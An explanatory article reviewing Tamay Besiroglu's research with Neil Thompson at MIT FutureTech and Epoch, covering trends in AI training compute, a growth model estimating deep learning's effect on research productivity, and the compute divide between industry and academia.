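# Tamay Besiroglu's research at MIT FutureTech with Neil Thompson, 2021 to 2024

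## The MIT FutureTech group, Epoch and the data they shared

Tamay Besiroglu researches the economics of computing and long-run trends in artificial intelligence (AI). In the early 2020s he belonged to MIT FutureTech, Neil Thompson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and co-founded Epoch, an AI forecasting organisation now called Epoch AI. With Thompson and others, he wrote one paper on how scientists' adoption of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, affects economic growth, and another on the gap in computing power between industry and university AI research. Both papers draw on records of the computation used to train published AI models. Thompson's group and Epoch's founders each compiled such records and pooled some of them.

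### Thompson's group

Thompson founded FutureTech in 2019, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's page *Neil Thompson*. He had earlier been an assistant professor of innovation and strategy at MIT's business school. He holds a doctorate in business and public policy and master's degrees in economics, statistics and computer science. His group includes both economists and computer scientists. MIT FutureTech says its purpose is to identify the trends that drive progress in computing and AI, and to work out how they affect science and prosperity.

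Much of Thompson's earlier work started from a worry about slowing progress in hardware. For decades, computing had become cheaper because the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years (Moore's law). Better algorithms might make up for the slowdown, so Thompson and a colleague surveyed 113 families of algorithms to see how much they had improved. Around half had not improved at all, while 30% to 43% had improved at least as much as hardware did under Moore's law, according to InfoQ's *MIT Researchers Investigate Deep Learning's Computational Burden* (2021).

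Deep learning made the worry more pressing because its successes seemed to depend on ever larger amounts of computation. To measure that dependence, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues reviewed 1,058 research papers on tasks such as image classification, question answering and machine translation for *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). They recorded each model's performance and any details given about the computation behind it, which many papers left out. In December 2021 the team put its data on a public website, Computer Progress, and invited other researchers to add their own results.

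### Besiroglu's posts and the founding of Epoch

Besiroglu's background was in forecasting. According to Epoch AI, he had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (an Oxford research centre on long-term risks to humanity), led strategy for Metaculus (a website where people submit probabilities for future events), and consulted for the UK government.

The affiliations on his papers give only rough dates for his MIT post. He is listed as an MIT author on Sevilla, Heim and colleagues' *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (February 2022) and as a member of FutureTech on Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson's *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (December 2022). On Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues' *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (January 2024), he gave both FutureTech and Epoch.

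Epoch grew directly out of the February 2022 paper. Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim, Anson Ho, Marius Hobbhahn, Pablo Villalobos and Besiroglu, who wrote the paper, founded the organisation in April 2022 with Edu Roldán, a software engineer, and announced it in June. Sevilla became director and Besiroglu associate director. They set out to collect data on trends in machine learning and to build quantitative models of when "transformative" AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Thompson and Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, advised them. Epoch reported in its 2023 appeal for funds that it had 13 staff, equal to nine full-time posts, and had received $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy. Rethink Priorities, another research organisation, was its fiscal sponsor.

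Open Philanthropy funded Epoch, supported FutureTech, and gave financial support to the three researchers who wrote the growth paper. Agreement between an Epoch estimate and a FutureTech estimate is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two groups with separate staff, funders and data, though the shared funding doesn't make the findings wrong.

### Counting the computation in a training run

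Both groups recorded training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating point operations, or FLOP. (FLOP per second, usually written FLOP/s, measures a chip's speed.) A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In each training step, the computer runs some examples through the network, measures the error of the output, works backwards to find how each parameter contributed to that error, and adjusts the parameters slightly. Training compute is the total arithmetic across all these steps.

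Authors of AI papers rarely report the total, so Sevilla and colleagues often had to infer it. They had two methods, both taken from an analysis that OpenAI published in 2018:

- Training compute = operations per training step × number of steps
- Training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It is always below one, because chips spend time waiting for data. Thompson and colleagues left this term out of the second formula. They called the simpler measure "hardware burden" and acknowledged that it was less precise.

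AlexNet, the image classifier whose victory in a 2012 competition drew wide attention to deep learning, illustrates both formulas. It trained on two graphics processors (GPUs) for five to six days. Five and a half days is about 475,000 seconds, so if each GPU could manage at most 1.6 trillion FLOP/s and utilisation was 30%, the second formula gives 2 × 1.6 trillion × 475,000 × 0.3, or roughly 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The first formula uses the number of operations per image and the number of images processed. One forward pass of an image takes about 1.4 billion operations and the backward pass about twice as many, for a total of 4.2 billion. The network trained on each of 1.2 million images about 90 times, which gives 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

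The two methods will not usually agree this closely. A utilisation of 20% would have given 3 × 10¹⁷ and one of 40% would have given 6 × 10¹⁷. When Sevilla and colleagues applied both methods to a few of the same papers, the results differed by up to a factor of about two, which they took as their margin of error. A second limitation is harder to quantify. The dataset understates the total compute used to develop a model because it covers only the final training run. It leaves out the trial runs researchers use to choose a network's size and settings, which papers seldom report.

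### Why error falls as compute grows

An uncertainty of a factor of two would be ruinous in many fields. Here it is tolerable, because the amounts span many orders of magnitude and because performance responds to compute slowly and regularly. The usual description is a power law:

error = a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute and a and b are constants that differ from task to task. Each doubling of compute then cuts the error by the same percentage, and on a graph with logarithmic axes the points fall along a straight line.

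Thompson and colleagues give a rough theoretical reason to expect this kind of relationship. Statistical error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times as much data. Modern networks work well when they have more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow fourfold too. Training compute scales with the product of the two, so halving the error takes at least 4 × 4 = 16 times the compute. Compute therefore grows with at least the fourth power of performance.

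Actual models did much worse than this. On ImageNet, a standard database of labelled photographs, Thompson and colleagues estimated b at 0.11, which implies roughly a ninth power, so halving the error takes 2⁹, or about 500, times the compute. Their 95% confidence interval ran from the 7th power to nearly the 14th, or from about 130 to about 15,000 times the compute. For question answering, the exponent, calculated from hardware burden, was 7.7. For object detection it was around 50, so even a large increase in compute would hardly reduce the error.

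These figures come from comparing models that different teams built in different years, so they could mix the effect of compute with that of better methods. Thompson and colleagues tried to separate the two by adding a time trend to the regression. The dependence on compute remained, and the trend implied that three years of algorithmic progress (better methods that let a model reach the same performance with less training compute) was equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power. The research on "scaling laws" that Besiroglu and colleagues cite in the growth paper provides cleaner evidence. In that research, test error again falls as a power law in model size and hence in compute.

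Thompson and colleagues extrapolated their curves in two ways. Even the more favourable extrapolation implied that reducing ImageNet error from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times more compute and cost on the order of $100 billion. They did not expect anyone to pay that much, so they expected progress to stall unless researchers found far more efficient methods.

### The 2022 compute trends paper

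To measure how fast compute was growing, Sevilla and colleagues assembled data on 123 "milestone" systems published between 1952 and 2022. Each system had to learn from data, come with experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable, for instance for having more than 1,000 citations or for its historical importance. They used their own judgment for systems from 2020 onwards, which were too recent for citations to mean much. They then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute over time. To account for uncertainty in the individual estimates, they repeated the fit on 1,000 resampled versions of the data, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between one half and two.

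| Period and type of model | Number of models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all models | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022, large-scale models | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

Until about 2010, training compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law. After that it doubled about every six months, and starting the deep learning era in 2012 barely changes the result. Heim (2023), in a summary also titled *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, put the growth over 12 years at 55 million-fold, compared with about 245-fold for the world's fastest supercomputer, and attributed the difference largely to higher spending.

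OpenAI's 2018 analysis, based on 15 systems, had found a much shorter doubling time of 3.4 months. The two results are compatible, since Sevilla and colleagues got 3.7 months when they restricted their own data to the years OpenAI had covered. Exceptionally large models began to appear in those years, starting with DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo in late 2015, and they make a single line drawn through all the points steeper. Sevilla and colleagues preferred to treat these models as a separate class, trained by large companies with 10 to 100 times the compute of typical systems of their day.

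The separate class for large models is the least secure part of the paper. The researchers first picked the models out by eye, then found a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. Moving the threshold changed the doubling time only slightly, from 10.3 to 11.6 months. They still said they were "not confident" in the distinction, and that the apparently slower growth of the largest models might be noise.

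Later data support the main trend better than the slowdown. In the closest update to the 2022 estimate, Epoch AI finds that the training compute of AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling every 5.6 months. For the leading language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives fivefold growth a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. These are not the same population as the large-scale models of 2022, but compute at the frontier has clearly grown faster than a ten-month doubling time would have suggested. The largest training run in Epoch AI's list of key findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a billion times the figure for AlexNet. Thompson's team was right that better performance would require enormous increases in compute. Developers have so far been willing to pay for them, but Epoch AI has warned that growth could slow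 after 2027. Its reasons are that longer training runs supplied about a third of past scaling and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense.

### One dataset for economists and forecasters

The two groups used each other's data. Sevilla and colleagues included part of the Computer Progress collection in their own dataset, with permission, and Thompson's project lists the compute trends paper under "our work" on the Computer Progress site. For the growth paper, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson extended the data behind *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. The compute divide paper uses 650 models from the collection that Sevilla and colleagues had begun.

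The same records could serve both purposes because each row describes a model and the research project that produced it. A forecaster mostly needs the date and the compute. With enough rows, they can estimate how fast compute is growing and use a scaling law to predict future performance. An economist can treat the computers as capital, the researchers as labour and a benchmark score as a measure of output. Economists rarely have all three for individual projects. For most sciences, American economists have to use surveys of how much each field spends on equipment. Adding the researchers' employers makes it possible to compare universities with companies.

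The weaknesses of the data affect forecasting and economic research differently. The compute figures leave out trial runs. If every team uses about as much compute on trials as on the final run, all the figures are too low by the same factor and the growth rate is unaffected. An economist's estimate of how much compute contributes to results would also be unaffected in that case, but it would be unreliable if well-funded teams ran proportionally more trials than poor ones. Forecasters of leading systems have good reason to study only notable models. Someone measuring the returns to research would also want data on failed projects, most of which never became papers. Both uses suffer when companies keep their systems closed, which Sevilla and colleagues listed among the limitations of their dataset in 2022.

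## The 2022 paper on deep learning in research and economic growth

Scientists who adopt deep learning come to rely more on computers. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson asked how economic growth would change if this spread through all of science and engineering. They estimated how much computing power contributes to new results in computer vision, put the estimate into a standard growth model, and concluded that US productivity growth could roughly double. The figures below come from their December 2022 preprint. The journal *Research Policy* published the paper in 2024, and Research Professional News (2024) reported the same broad conclusion from that version: AI could greatly raise the efficiency of research and help stimulate growth.

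### Why it matters how research uses capital

An economy can add computers and laboratory equipment faster than it can add scientists. Savings pay for equipment, so the stock of equipment grows along with the economy, while the number of scientists depends in the long run on population. If a new technique lets researchers get more out of equipment, firms have a reason to buy more. The extra equipment yields more ideas, the ideas raise output, and part of the extra output pays for still more equipment.

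The paper expresses this with an idea production function, an equation for the rate at which research produces new ideas:

Ȧ = B × A^θ × S^γ × C^β

Here A is the existing stock of ideas, or level of technology, and Ȧ is the rate at which it grows. S is human capital, the quality-adjusted input of scientists. C is the capital they use, in this case computing power, and B is a constant. The exponents β and γ are elasticities, so 1% more compute raises the rate of new ideas by β%, and 1% more human capital raises it by γ%. The exponent θ describes how past discoveries affect later ones. They help if θ is positive, but if θ is below one, they don't help enough to keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate unless research inputs grow too.

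In the rest of the model, firms produce goods with capital and labour, households save a fixed fraction of output as new capital, and fixed fractions of capital and labour go to research. Let n be the growth rate of the labour force and g the growth rate of technology. In the steady state, where every growth rate is constant, capital grows at g + n, the same rate as output. The idea production function then requires that

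(1 − θ)g = β(g + n) + γn

which rearranges to

g = n(β + γ) / (1 − β − θ)

The β in the denominator represents the feedback from growth to investment and back to growth. If β rises and γ falls by the same amount, the numerator stays the same, the denominator shrinks, and growth is permanently faster.

The constant B, the savings rate and the fraction of workers in research do not appear in the formula. A tool that doubled every scientist's output would therefore cause a temporary burst of growth but leave the long-run rate, g, unchanged. Deep learning has to alter the exponents to change that rate. The model is semi-endogenous because research drives productivity, but g is proportional to population growth, n.

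To apply the formula, the authors needed to know how far deep learning shifts research towards capital. In a competitive market, firms spend on each input in proportion to its elasticity, so the capital share of research spending should equal β/(β + γ). In US science and engineering the share is about 6%, and in most fields it is below 20%.

### Measuring progress, compute and talent

The main dataset covers 151 vision models published between 2012 and 2021 (an appendix gives 148). The regressions use 136 of these models, of which 96 classify ImageNet photographs and 40 detect objects in MS COCO, a collection of 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects. Besiroglu and his co-authors estimated training compute by the two methods that Sevilla and colleagues used.

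Progress was harder to measure because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, whereas technology in a growth model has no ceiling. The authors therefore assumed that accuracy P relates to technology by P = A/(1 + A), which makes A the odds of a correct answer. If earlier models were right 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and a new one is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), the gain is the natural logarithm of 4/3, or 0.29. Going from 95% to 96% counts for almost as much, 0.23, because it removes a fifth of the remaining errors. The authors compared each model with the median performance of the baseline models researchers were using at the time.

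They trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to measure each team's human capital. Its inputs included the authors' past publications, citations and h-index (a combined measure of output and citations), their institutions' rankings and grant income, and team size. The network compressed these inputs into a single number, then used it to predict how many citations the paper would receive and the prestige of the journal or conference that would publish it. On 4,081 papers held back from training, the number accounted for more than 55% of the variation in these outcomes, four to five times as much as the h-index or a count of earlier papers. It also worked for teams of junior researchers, whose citation records are not very informative.

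The regression then relates the logarithm of each model's gain to the logarithms of its compute and its team's human capital. It also adjusts for extra training data and for models that re-implement earlier work. Year effects stand in for the stock of ideas, so the regression in effect compares models from the same year. This assumes that all teams in a given year could draw on the same knowledge, which is reasonable for a field that published most of its methods and code. If the strongest teams kept secrets, the regression would attribute their advantage to human capital and understate the role of compute.

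### The estimates

Besiroglu and his coauthors ran each regression with and without a time trend, so the results below are ranges. The capital shares follow from the two elasticities, and the growth rates come from the calculation in the next part.

| Task | Models | Elasticity for compute (β) | Elasticity for human capital (γ) | Implied capital share | Implied productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
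| Image classification | 96 | 0.111 to 0.140 | 0.246 to 0.350 | 29% to 31% | 1.6% to 1.8% |
| Object detection | 40 | 0.246 to 0.253 | 0.319 to 0.352 | 41% to 44% | 3.1% to 3.9% |
| Both tasks pooled | 136 | 0.145 to 0.176 | 0.278 to 0.298 | 34% to 37% | 2.1% to 2.4% |

A firm doing this kind of research should therefore spend between 29% and 44% of its budget on computing. The authors prefer the pooled estimates, which use the most data and are the most precise. The capital share was significantly above 15% in every regression. The gap of roughly ten percentage points between the two tasks was not statistically significant, but it is enough to double the implied growth rate.

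The result does not depend on a few unusual models or on the choice of time period. Besiroglu and his coauthors re-estimated the object detection regressions with every possible set of three models removed, and the other regressions on a million random samples that each left out five models. Most estimates stayed close to the originals. The elasticities changed only modestly when they grouped models into periods of 6 or 18 months instead of a year.

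The human capital measure is a more serious source of uncertainty. Besiroglu and his coauthors acknowledge that it has no natural unit, so a team that scores twice as high does not necessarily supply twice the input. If the true input rose with the square of the network's score, γ would be half the estimate and the pooled capital share would be over 50%. If it rose with the square root, γ would double and the share would be a little over 20%. The authors also point out that errors in the compute estimates push β down, which makes their capital share too low. By the same logic, errors in the human capital scores push γ down, which makes the share too high.

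### From capital shares to a doubling of growth

The authors extended their estimate from vision research to the whole economy by treating the spread of deep learning as a one-time shock that raises the capital intensity of all research to the estimated level. They set θ at 0.5 and γ at 0.4, within the wide ranges from earlier studies (0.02 to 1.44 for θ and 0.10 to 0.85 for γ). Their published growth rates imply that n is 1%.

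They did not put their estimated β into the formula as it stood. They kept γ at 0.4 and chose β to give the estimated capital share. For the pooled regression without a trend, that means

β = 0.4 × 0.145/0.278 = 0.209

g = 1% × (0.209 + 0.4)/(1 − 0.209 − 0.5) = 2.1%

With the trend, β is 0.236 and g is 2.4%. US productivity grew by an average of 1.2% a year from 1948 to 2021, so these rates would be 1.7 to 2 times the historical average. They would be 2.6 to 3 times the 0.8% average since 2000. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) say they would consider a doubling of long-run growth from 2% to 4% transformational, given how hard even small improvements have been to achieve.

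The paper's growth result depends heavily on the scaling of β. The following checks use the paper's formula but are not in the paper. Inserting the pooled estimates of both elasticities directly, with θ still at 0.5, gives growth of only 1.2% to 1.5%. The same formula gives about 0.9% for today's 6% capital share, so research with deep learning would still speed up growth, but by a third to two thirds.

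The two versions differ in what they assume about researchers. With γ fixed at 0.4, deep learning adds a large contribution from compute without reducing the contribution from people, and the sum of the two elasticities rises from about 0.43 to more than 0.6. In the regressions, the sum is between 0.42 and 0.47, which looks more like a shift from people to computers than an addition. The doubling therefore depends on fixing γ at 0.4. That choice can be defended, because a measure built from benchmark accuracy need not have the same scale as technology in the wider economy, and the ratio of the elasticities may carry over better than their absolute size.

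It also depends on θ. With the authors' scaled values of β, lowering θ to 0.3 brings growth down to between 1.2% and 1.4%, and raising it to 0.7 gives 6.7% to 10%. The formula becomes very sensitive as β + θ approaches one, as these further calculations show for θ = 0.5 and γ = 0.4:

| Capital share of research spending | β | Steady-state growth |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.03 | 0.9% |
| 15% | 0.07 | 1.1% |
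| 20% | 0.10 | 1.25% |
| 35% | 0.22 | 2.2% |
| 44% | 0.31 | 3.8% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 8% |
| about 56% or more | 0.50 or more | no finite steady state |

At a capital share of 56%, each round of investment generates enough new ideas to pay for a round at least as large, and growth accelerates without limit. The highest estimate for object detection is 12 percentage points below that. This is not evidence that explosive growth is near, because the threshold depends on θ, which nobody has measured well. The table does show that a modest error in the estimated capital share could change the predicted acceleration from mild to enormous. Besiroglu and his coauthors raised the possibility that better AI techniques would keep making research more capital-intensive. They cited earlier theoretical work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which this process ends in fully automated idea production and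 unbounded growth, and they left the question for future research.

### Can two vision tasks represent all research?

The models in the dataset came from people trying to improve deep learning itself, but the growth forecast concerns chemists, engineers and biologists who would use deep learning in their own research. The estimates apply to those fields only if compute contributes about as much there as it does in training better image classifiers.

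The authors gave several reasons to think their findings might hold in other fields. Deep learning systems in different fields share the same basic methods, and the transformer, a network design well represented in their data, also performs well in programming, chemistry and biology. Studies of scaling laws had found similar relationships between compute and the best model size for images, language, mathematics and video. These are good reasons to expect models in other fields to improve with compute, but they are weaker evidence about research as a whole, since researchers may still have months of laboratory work to do even with a better prediction of how a molecule behaves.

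Vision researchers also have unusually large amounts of labelled data. If data and compute complement each other, as they do in the authors' simple model, extra compute achieves less where data are scarce. Protein structures, for instance, are slow and expensive to determine. But the authors noted that results from language modelling suggested a larger model can partly make up for having less data. They also expected companies and governments to pay for simulations, sensors and synthetic data wherever the research was valuable enough.

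The second reply is more convincing. In the language-model formula that the authors cite, model size and data reduce error through separate terms that are added together, so increasing model size cannot remove the error caused by a shortage of data. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the tasks that are hard for AI are typically those with little data, and that human judgment matters most there. This assumption, if correct, suggests that the vision estimates would be too high for fields with little data.

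Selective reporting could bias the estimates even within vision. The dataset contains only models whose developers published enough detail to calculate their compute. Teams with large computing budgets may be both more likely to report their compute and better at using it, which would make compute look more productive than it is. Besiroglu and his coauthors thought any such bias was small, because leading conferences ask researchers to describe their hardware, most teams use similar software, and two methods of estimating compute allowed them to include papers that reported only one kind of detail. They added that skill in running large training jobs would also raise the human capital estimate, so the effect on the capital share could go either way. They also argued that compute varied by more than four orders of magnitude, which would far outweigh differences in efficiency. Compute does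 vary that much among the image classification models, but it spans only about two orders of magnitude among the object detection models, which produce the highest growth rates.

Even if the estimates are right, the forecast applies only if all research becomes as capital-intensive as computer vision. The paper states this condition but does not predict when, or whether, it will be met. It notes that slow adoption would prolong the transition, and that the overall gain would be smaller if AI helped little in some fields. If deep learning raised the capital share across the economy to 20%, growth would be about 1.25%, close to the average since 1948 (see the table above).

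Besiroglu and his coauthors also assumed that discoveries made with deep learning are as useful to later researchers as any others, so that θ stays the same. They saw arguments on both sides. A neural network may give the right answer without an explanation that anyone can build on, but other teams can copy and adapt a trained model very easily.

### Can compute replace researchers?

The idea production function has an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly one between compute and researchers. σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is one, the capital share stays constant however much compute grows relative to the number of scientists. In the model, compute grows about twice as fast as the scientific workforce under present conditions. If σ were below one, the capital share would fall as compute outgrew the workforce, the number of scientists would increasingly limit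 the production of ideas, and the acceleration would fade.

The authors tested the assumption by fitting a more general equation in which σ can take other values. That equation is hard to estimate directly, so they used a standard approximation that adds one term to the regression, the square of the difference between log human capital and log compute. If σ is one, the coefficient on this term is zero. They repeated the estimate on 10,000 resampled datasets, and the values of σ clustered tightly around one. For the tasks with the most data, the values were slightly above one, which the authors took as a sign that their capital shares were, if anything, too low.

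This is useful evidence against strong complementarity within the sample, but it isn't conclusive. The approximation is an expansion around σ = 1, so it loses accuracy away from that value. The data also come from teams that all had both researchers and computers, in proportions that were normal between 2012 and 2021. But the long-run forecast requires substitution to remain just as easy when compute is far more abundant relative to people.

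Some later models assume the opposite. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so the tasks that machines do badly become bottlenecks. In that model, if machines account for 30% of research spending, making them 1% better speeds up progress by 0.3%. As machines improve, their share of spending shrinks and each further improvement adds less, whereas in the 2022 paper the capital share stays constant. The elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour is also central to the model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which concerns AI systems that could replace human AI researchers entirely.

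## The 2024 paper on the computing gap between industry and universities

Companies have far more computing power than university AI researchers, a difference known as the compute divide. The growth paper leaves out this divide and treats researchers as a single group that can use whatever computing power the economy's savings pay for. In their January 2024 paper, Besiroglu, Thompson and four colleagues measured how the divide had changed who does which kinds of AI research, and argued that it would also leave influential models with less outside scrutiny.

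### Where the idea came from

Ahmed and Wahed (2020) coined the term in its current sense in *The De-democratization of AI*. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to see who had published more since 2012, when AlexNet's success made deep learning suddenly popular. Few researchers had expected this, so they treated it as a natural experiment. They used conferences in other areas of computer science, which deep learning had barely affected, to estimate how many papers each type of institution would otherwise have published at AI conferences.

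| Type of institution | Papers per AI conference per year, compared with the estimate |
|---|---|
| Large technology firms | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1 to 50 in the world | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 201 to 300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301 to 500 | 5 fewer |

These results show a divide between rich institutions and the rest. Elite universities gained almost as much as the firms, partly by collaborating with them. The evidence that compute was responsible is less direct, because deep learning also made large datasets and trained specialists more valuable, and the comparison measures the combined effect of all three. Ahmed and Wahed therefore also analysed the wording of the papers and found that large firms published more on deep learning than either elite or non-elite universities. They concluded that unequal access to compute explained part of the divergence.

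Nur Ahmed later joined FutureTech, which held a workshop on the compute divide in July 2022. In 2023 he, Muntasir Wahed and Thompson published an article in *Science* on industry's growing lead. Thompson told MIT Sloan, the university's business school, that academics were being "priced out". According to the article, industry's share of the ten biggest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. By 2021, industry's image classification models had on average 29 times as many parameters as academic ones. The three researchers wanted universities to have enough capacity to audit industry's models or build alternatives in the public interest, but did not think universities needed any particular share of AI research. In a follow-up for Brookings, a Washington think tank, Ahmed and Thompson added that concentration could reduce competition, even in research.

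The *Science* article used the number of parameters as a stand-in for compute, while the 2024 paper could use estimates of training compute from the dataset that Sevilla and colleagues started.

### Who trains the largest models

Besiroglu and colleagues studied about 650 notable models. They compared each model with others of its time and identified who had trained the quarter that used the most compute. In the early 2010s, academic labs produced around 65% of these large models. By the early 2020s their share was about 10%, and in 2022 companies working alone produced about 81%. Collaborations have accounted for about a fifth since 2012.

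Universities were not necessarily training smaller models than before, because the threshold for the top quarter rises every year. If typical training compute doubles every six months while a university's doubles every two years, the university falls behind by a factor of 64 in four years.

The choice of models could have exaggerated the shift, since companies can easily put their own models into wide use. The researchers therefore excluded models that counted as notable only because of how many people used them or where their developers had deployed them. Each remaining model had set a new record, was historically important or was among the most cited of its period. The percentages still cover only influential models, so readers can infer little from them about the much larger number of ordinary research projects.

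The gap was widest for self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled data and include large language models. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies working alone produced 16 and academic institutions working alone produced one. The largest self-supervised model from an academic-led team, the protein model ProtT5-XXL, was trained on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory but used less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest model. Chinese research organisations trained a notable fraction of the large models made outside industry. Besiroglu and colleagues suggested that the divide might be narrower in China, where government-sponsored labs provide generous funding and compute.

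They also looked at the hardware used for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. Teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did, and about 30% of industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team. It is unclear how many papers these figures cover. A chart caption gives 2,333, probably the whole conference, but the methods section describes a random sample of 519, of which the researchers could infer training compute for 109.

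### What academics work on instead

Besiroglu and colleagues used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications, to see whether academics were leaving compute-intensive topics. They counted words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers from the 25 largest topics in machine learning. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in these words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the proportion of papers written only by academics. The fall was steeper in language research, at 2.76% for language modelling and 2.43% for natural language processing as a whole. Compute-related words became 33.0% more common in industry abstracts and 17.8% more common in academic ones.

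The word list is a weak point because it may partly measure how closely a topic follows industry's interests, which would produce the same correlation even if compute played no role. The researchers drew the list from abstracts describing models trained with at least 10¹⁹ FLOP, many of them trained by companies. Some entries, such as "Megatron", "Gshard" and "530B", are the names or sizes of particular industry models. Others, such as "size", "days" and "costs", are common in any kind of research. Besiroglu and colleagues reported that the pattern held under reasonable changes to the list, particularly in language research. But the main comparison is between topics, so it has only 25 data points, even though they are based on a million papers.

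The researchers expected academics to turn to models that companies had already trained and released, such as BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT or its close relatives more than tripled from 2019 to 2021, when it reached 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. The count includes papers that adapted or investigated BERT, but not those that only compared another model with it. It shows how useful a free pre-trained model can be, but not how many academics switched to BERT because they lacked compute, since it includes papers by researchers of every affiliation.

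### The code-release result

The paper's evidence on openness comes from a sample of 565 NeurIPS papers, of which only 94 presented a new model. Code had been released for 69 of these, or 73%. Besiroglu and colleagues used a logistic regression, which relates the odds of an event to several factors at once, to compare papers with different proportions of industry authors. They adjusted for the year and the number of authors.

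The coefficient on industry authorship was −1.52. To turn this into a probability, start with the all-academic teams, 81.4% of whom released their code:

odds for an all-academic team = 0.814 / 0.186 = 4.38

odds for an all-industry team = 4.38 × e^(−1.52) = 0.96

probability for an all-industry team = 0.96 / 1.96 = 49%

Academic teams released code 81% of the time and industry-only teams 49%, which makes industry-only teams about 40% less likely to release it. The paper's main text gives this figure as about 32%, which is the difference in percentage points.

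The estimate is also very imprecise because it is based on 94 papers, 25 of them without code. The result is statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the reported standard error of 0.719 gives a 95% confidence interval for the coefficient from −2.93 to −0.11. If the academic rate is held at 81%, the industry rate could be anywhere from 19% to 80%. Industry teams probably released code less often, but the difference could be very small or very large.

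The change over time was larger than the estimated effect of industry authorship. The coefficient for 2021 was 2.13, so the odds of releasing code were about eight times as high as in the earliest year of the sample. By this estimate, an all-industry team in 2021 was more likely to release its code than an all-academic team had been in that earliest year.

### The case that scrutiny will suffer

All these measurements are correlations. Besiroglu and colleagues combined them with an argument about incentives to predict that techniques that need a lot of compute will spread more slowly and that outsiders will examine the resulting models less closely.

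The first prediction is that if companies do most of the compute-intensive research, less of it will become public than if universities had the computers. Companies lose some of the commercial value of a discovery when competitors can copy it. They do have reasons to publish, such as recruiting staff, impressing investors and preventing a rival from patenting the same idea. But academics build careers on publication, and the code-release data suggest that they share more.

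Less sharing makes outside testing harder. Companies test their own models, and have good reason to, since a more reliable model is worth more. Besiroglu and colleagues doubted that this was enough, because customers and regulators often don't understand the risks, harms such as declining trust in online information fall on society at large, and being first to market can be more profitable than being careful. Academics, especially those with tenure, can publish unwelcome findings at less risk to their jobs. Besiroglu and colleagues cited a critique of large language models published in 2021. One of its authors at Google had reportedly lost her job over it the year before.

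The argument is plausible, but the paper does not measure scrutiny, either by counting independent evaluations or by comparing how many flaws outsiders found in academic and industry models. BERT is also an awkward example, because a company trained it, yet outside researchers studied it so intensively that the work became known as "BERTology". This suggests that scrutiny depends less on who trains a model than on whether the developer lets others examine it. The concern is stronger for models that companies keep closed and universities cannot afford to reproduce.

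The shift in research topics may also have causes other than lack of compute. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledged that academic research is more varied and often needs little compute. A small improvement in a well-studied method may be worth a lot to a company but offer little scientific novelty. Some academics would therefore have avoided the largest models even with bigger budgets.

### A survey that points the other way

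For *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues at a Georgetown University policy centre surveyed AI researchers in the United States in mid-2022 about what was limiting their work. They received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Two thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia and 29% in industry.

Most respondents were more concerned about people and data than about compute. For their most significant recent project, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. They also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute.

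Academics and industry researchers reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours on their most demanding projects. This can be consistent with the fivefold hardware gap at NeurIPS because GPU-hours depend on running time as well as the number of GPUs. Eight GPUs running for five days and 40 GPUs running for one day both use 960 GPU-hours, although the second set-up is five times as powerful. GPU-hours also ignore differences between chips, and Gelles and colleagues noted that academics might be using cheaper, slower ones.

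The survey has its own weaknesses. The responses came from less than 2% of the roughly 31,000 researchers whose contact details the team had compiled. The survey also took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which greatly increased interest in large language models. Researchers can also adapt to scarcity. One respondent described deliberately choosing projects that a lack of resources would not block. Such a researcher may report few problems with compute, even though the compute divide shaped their choice of project.

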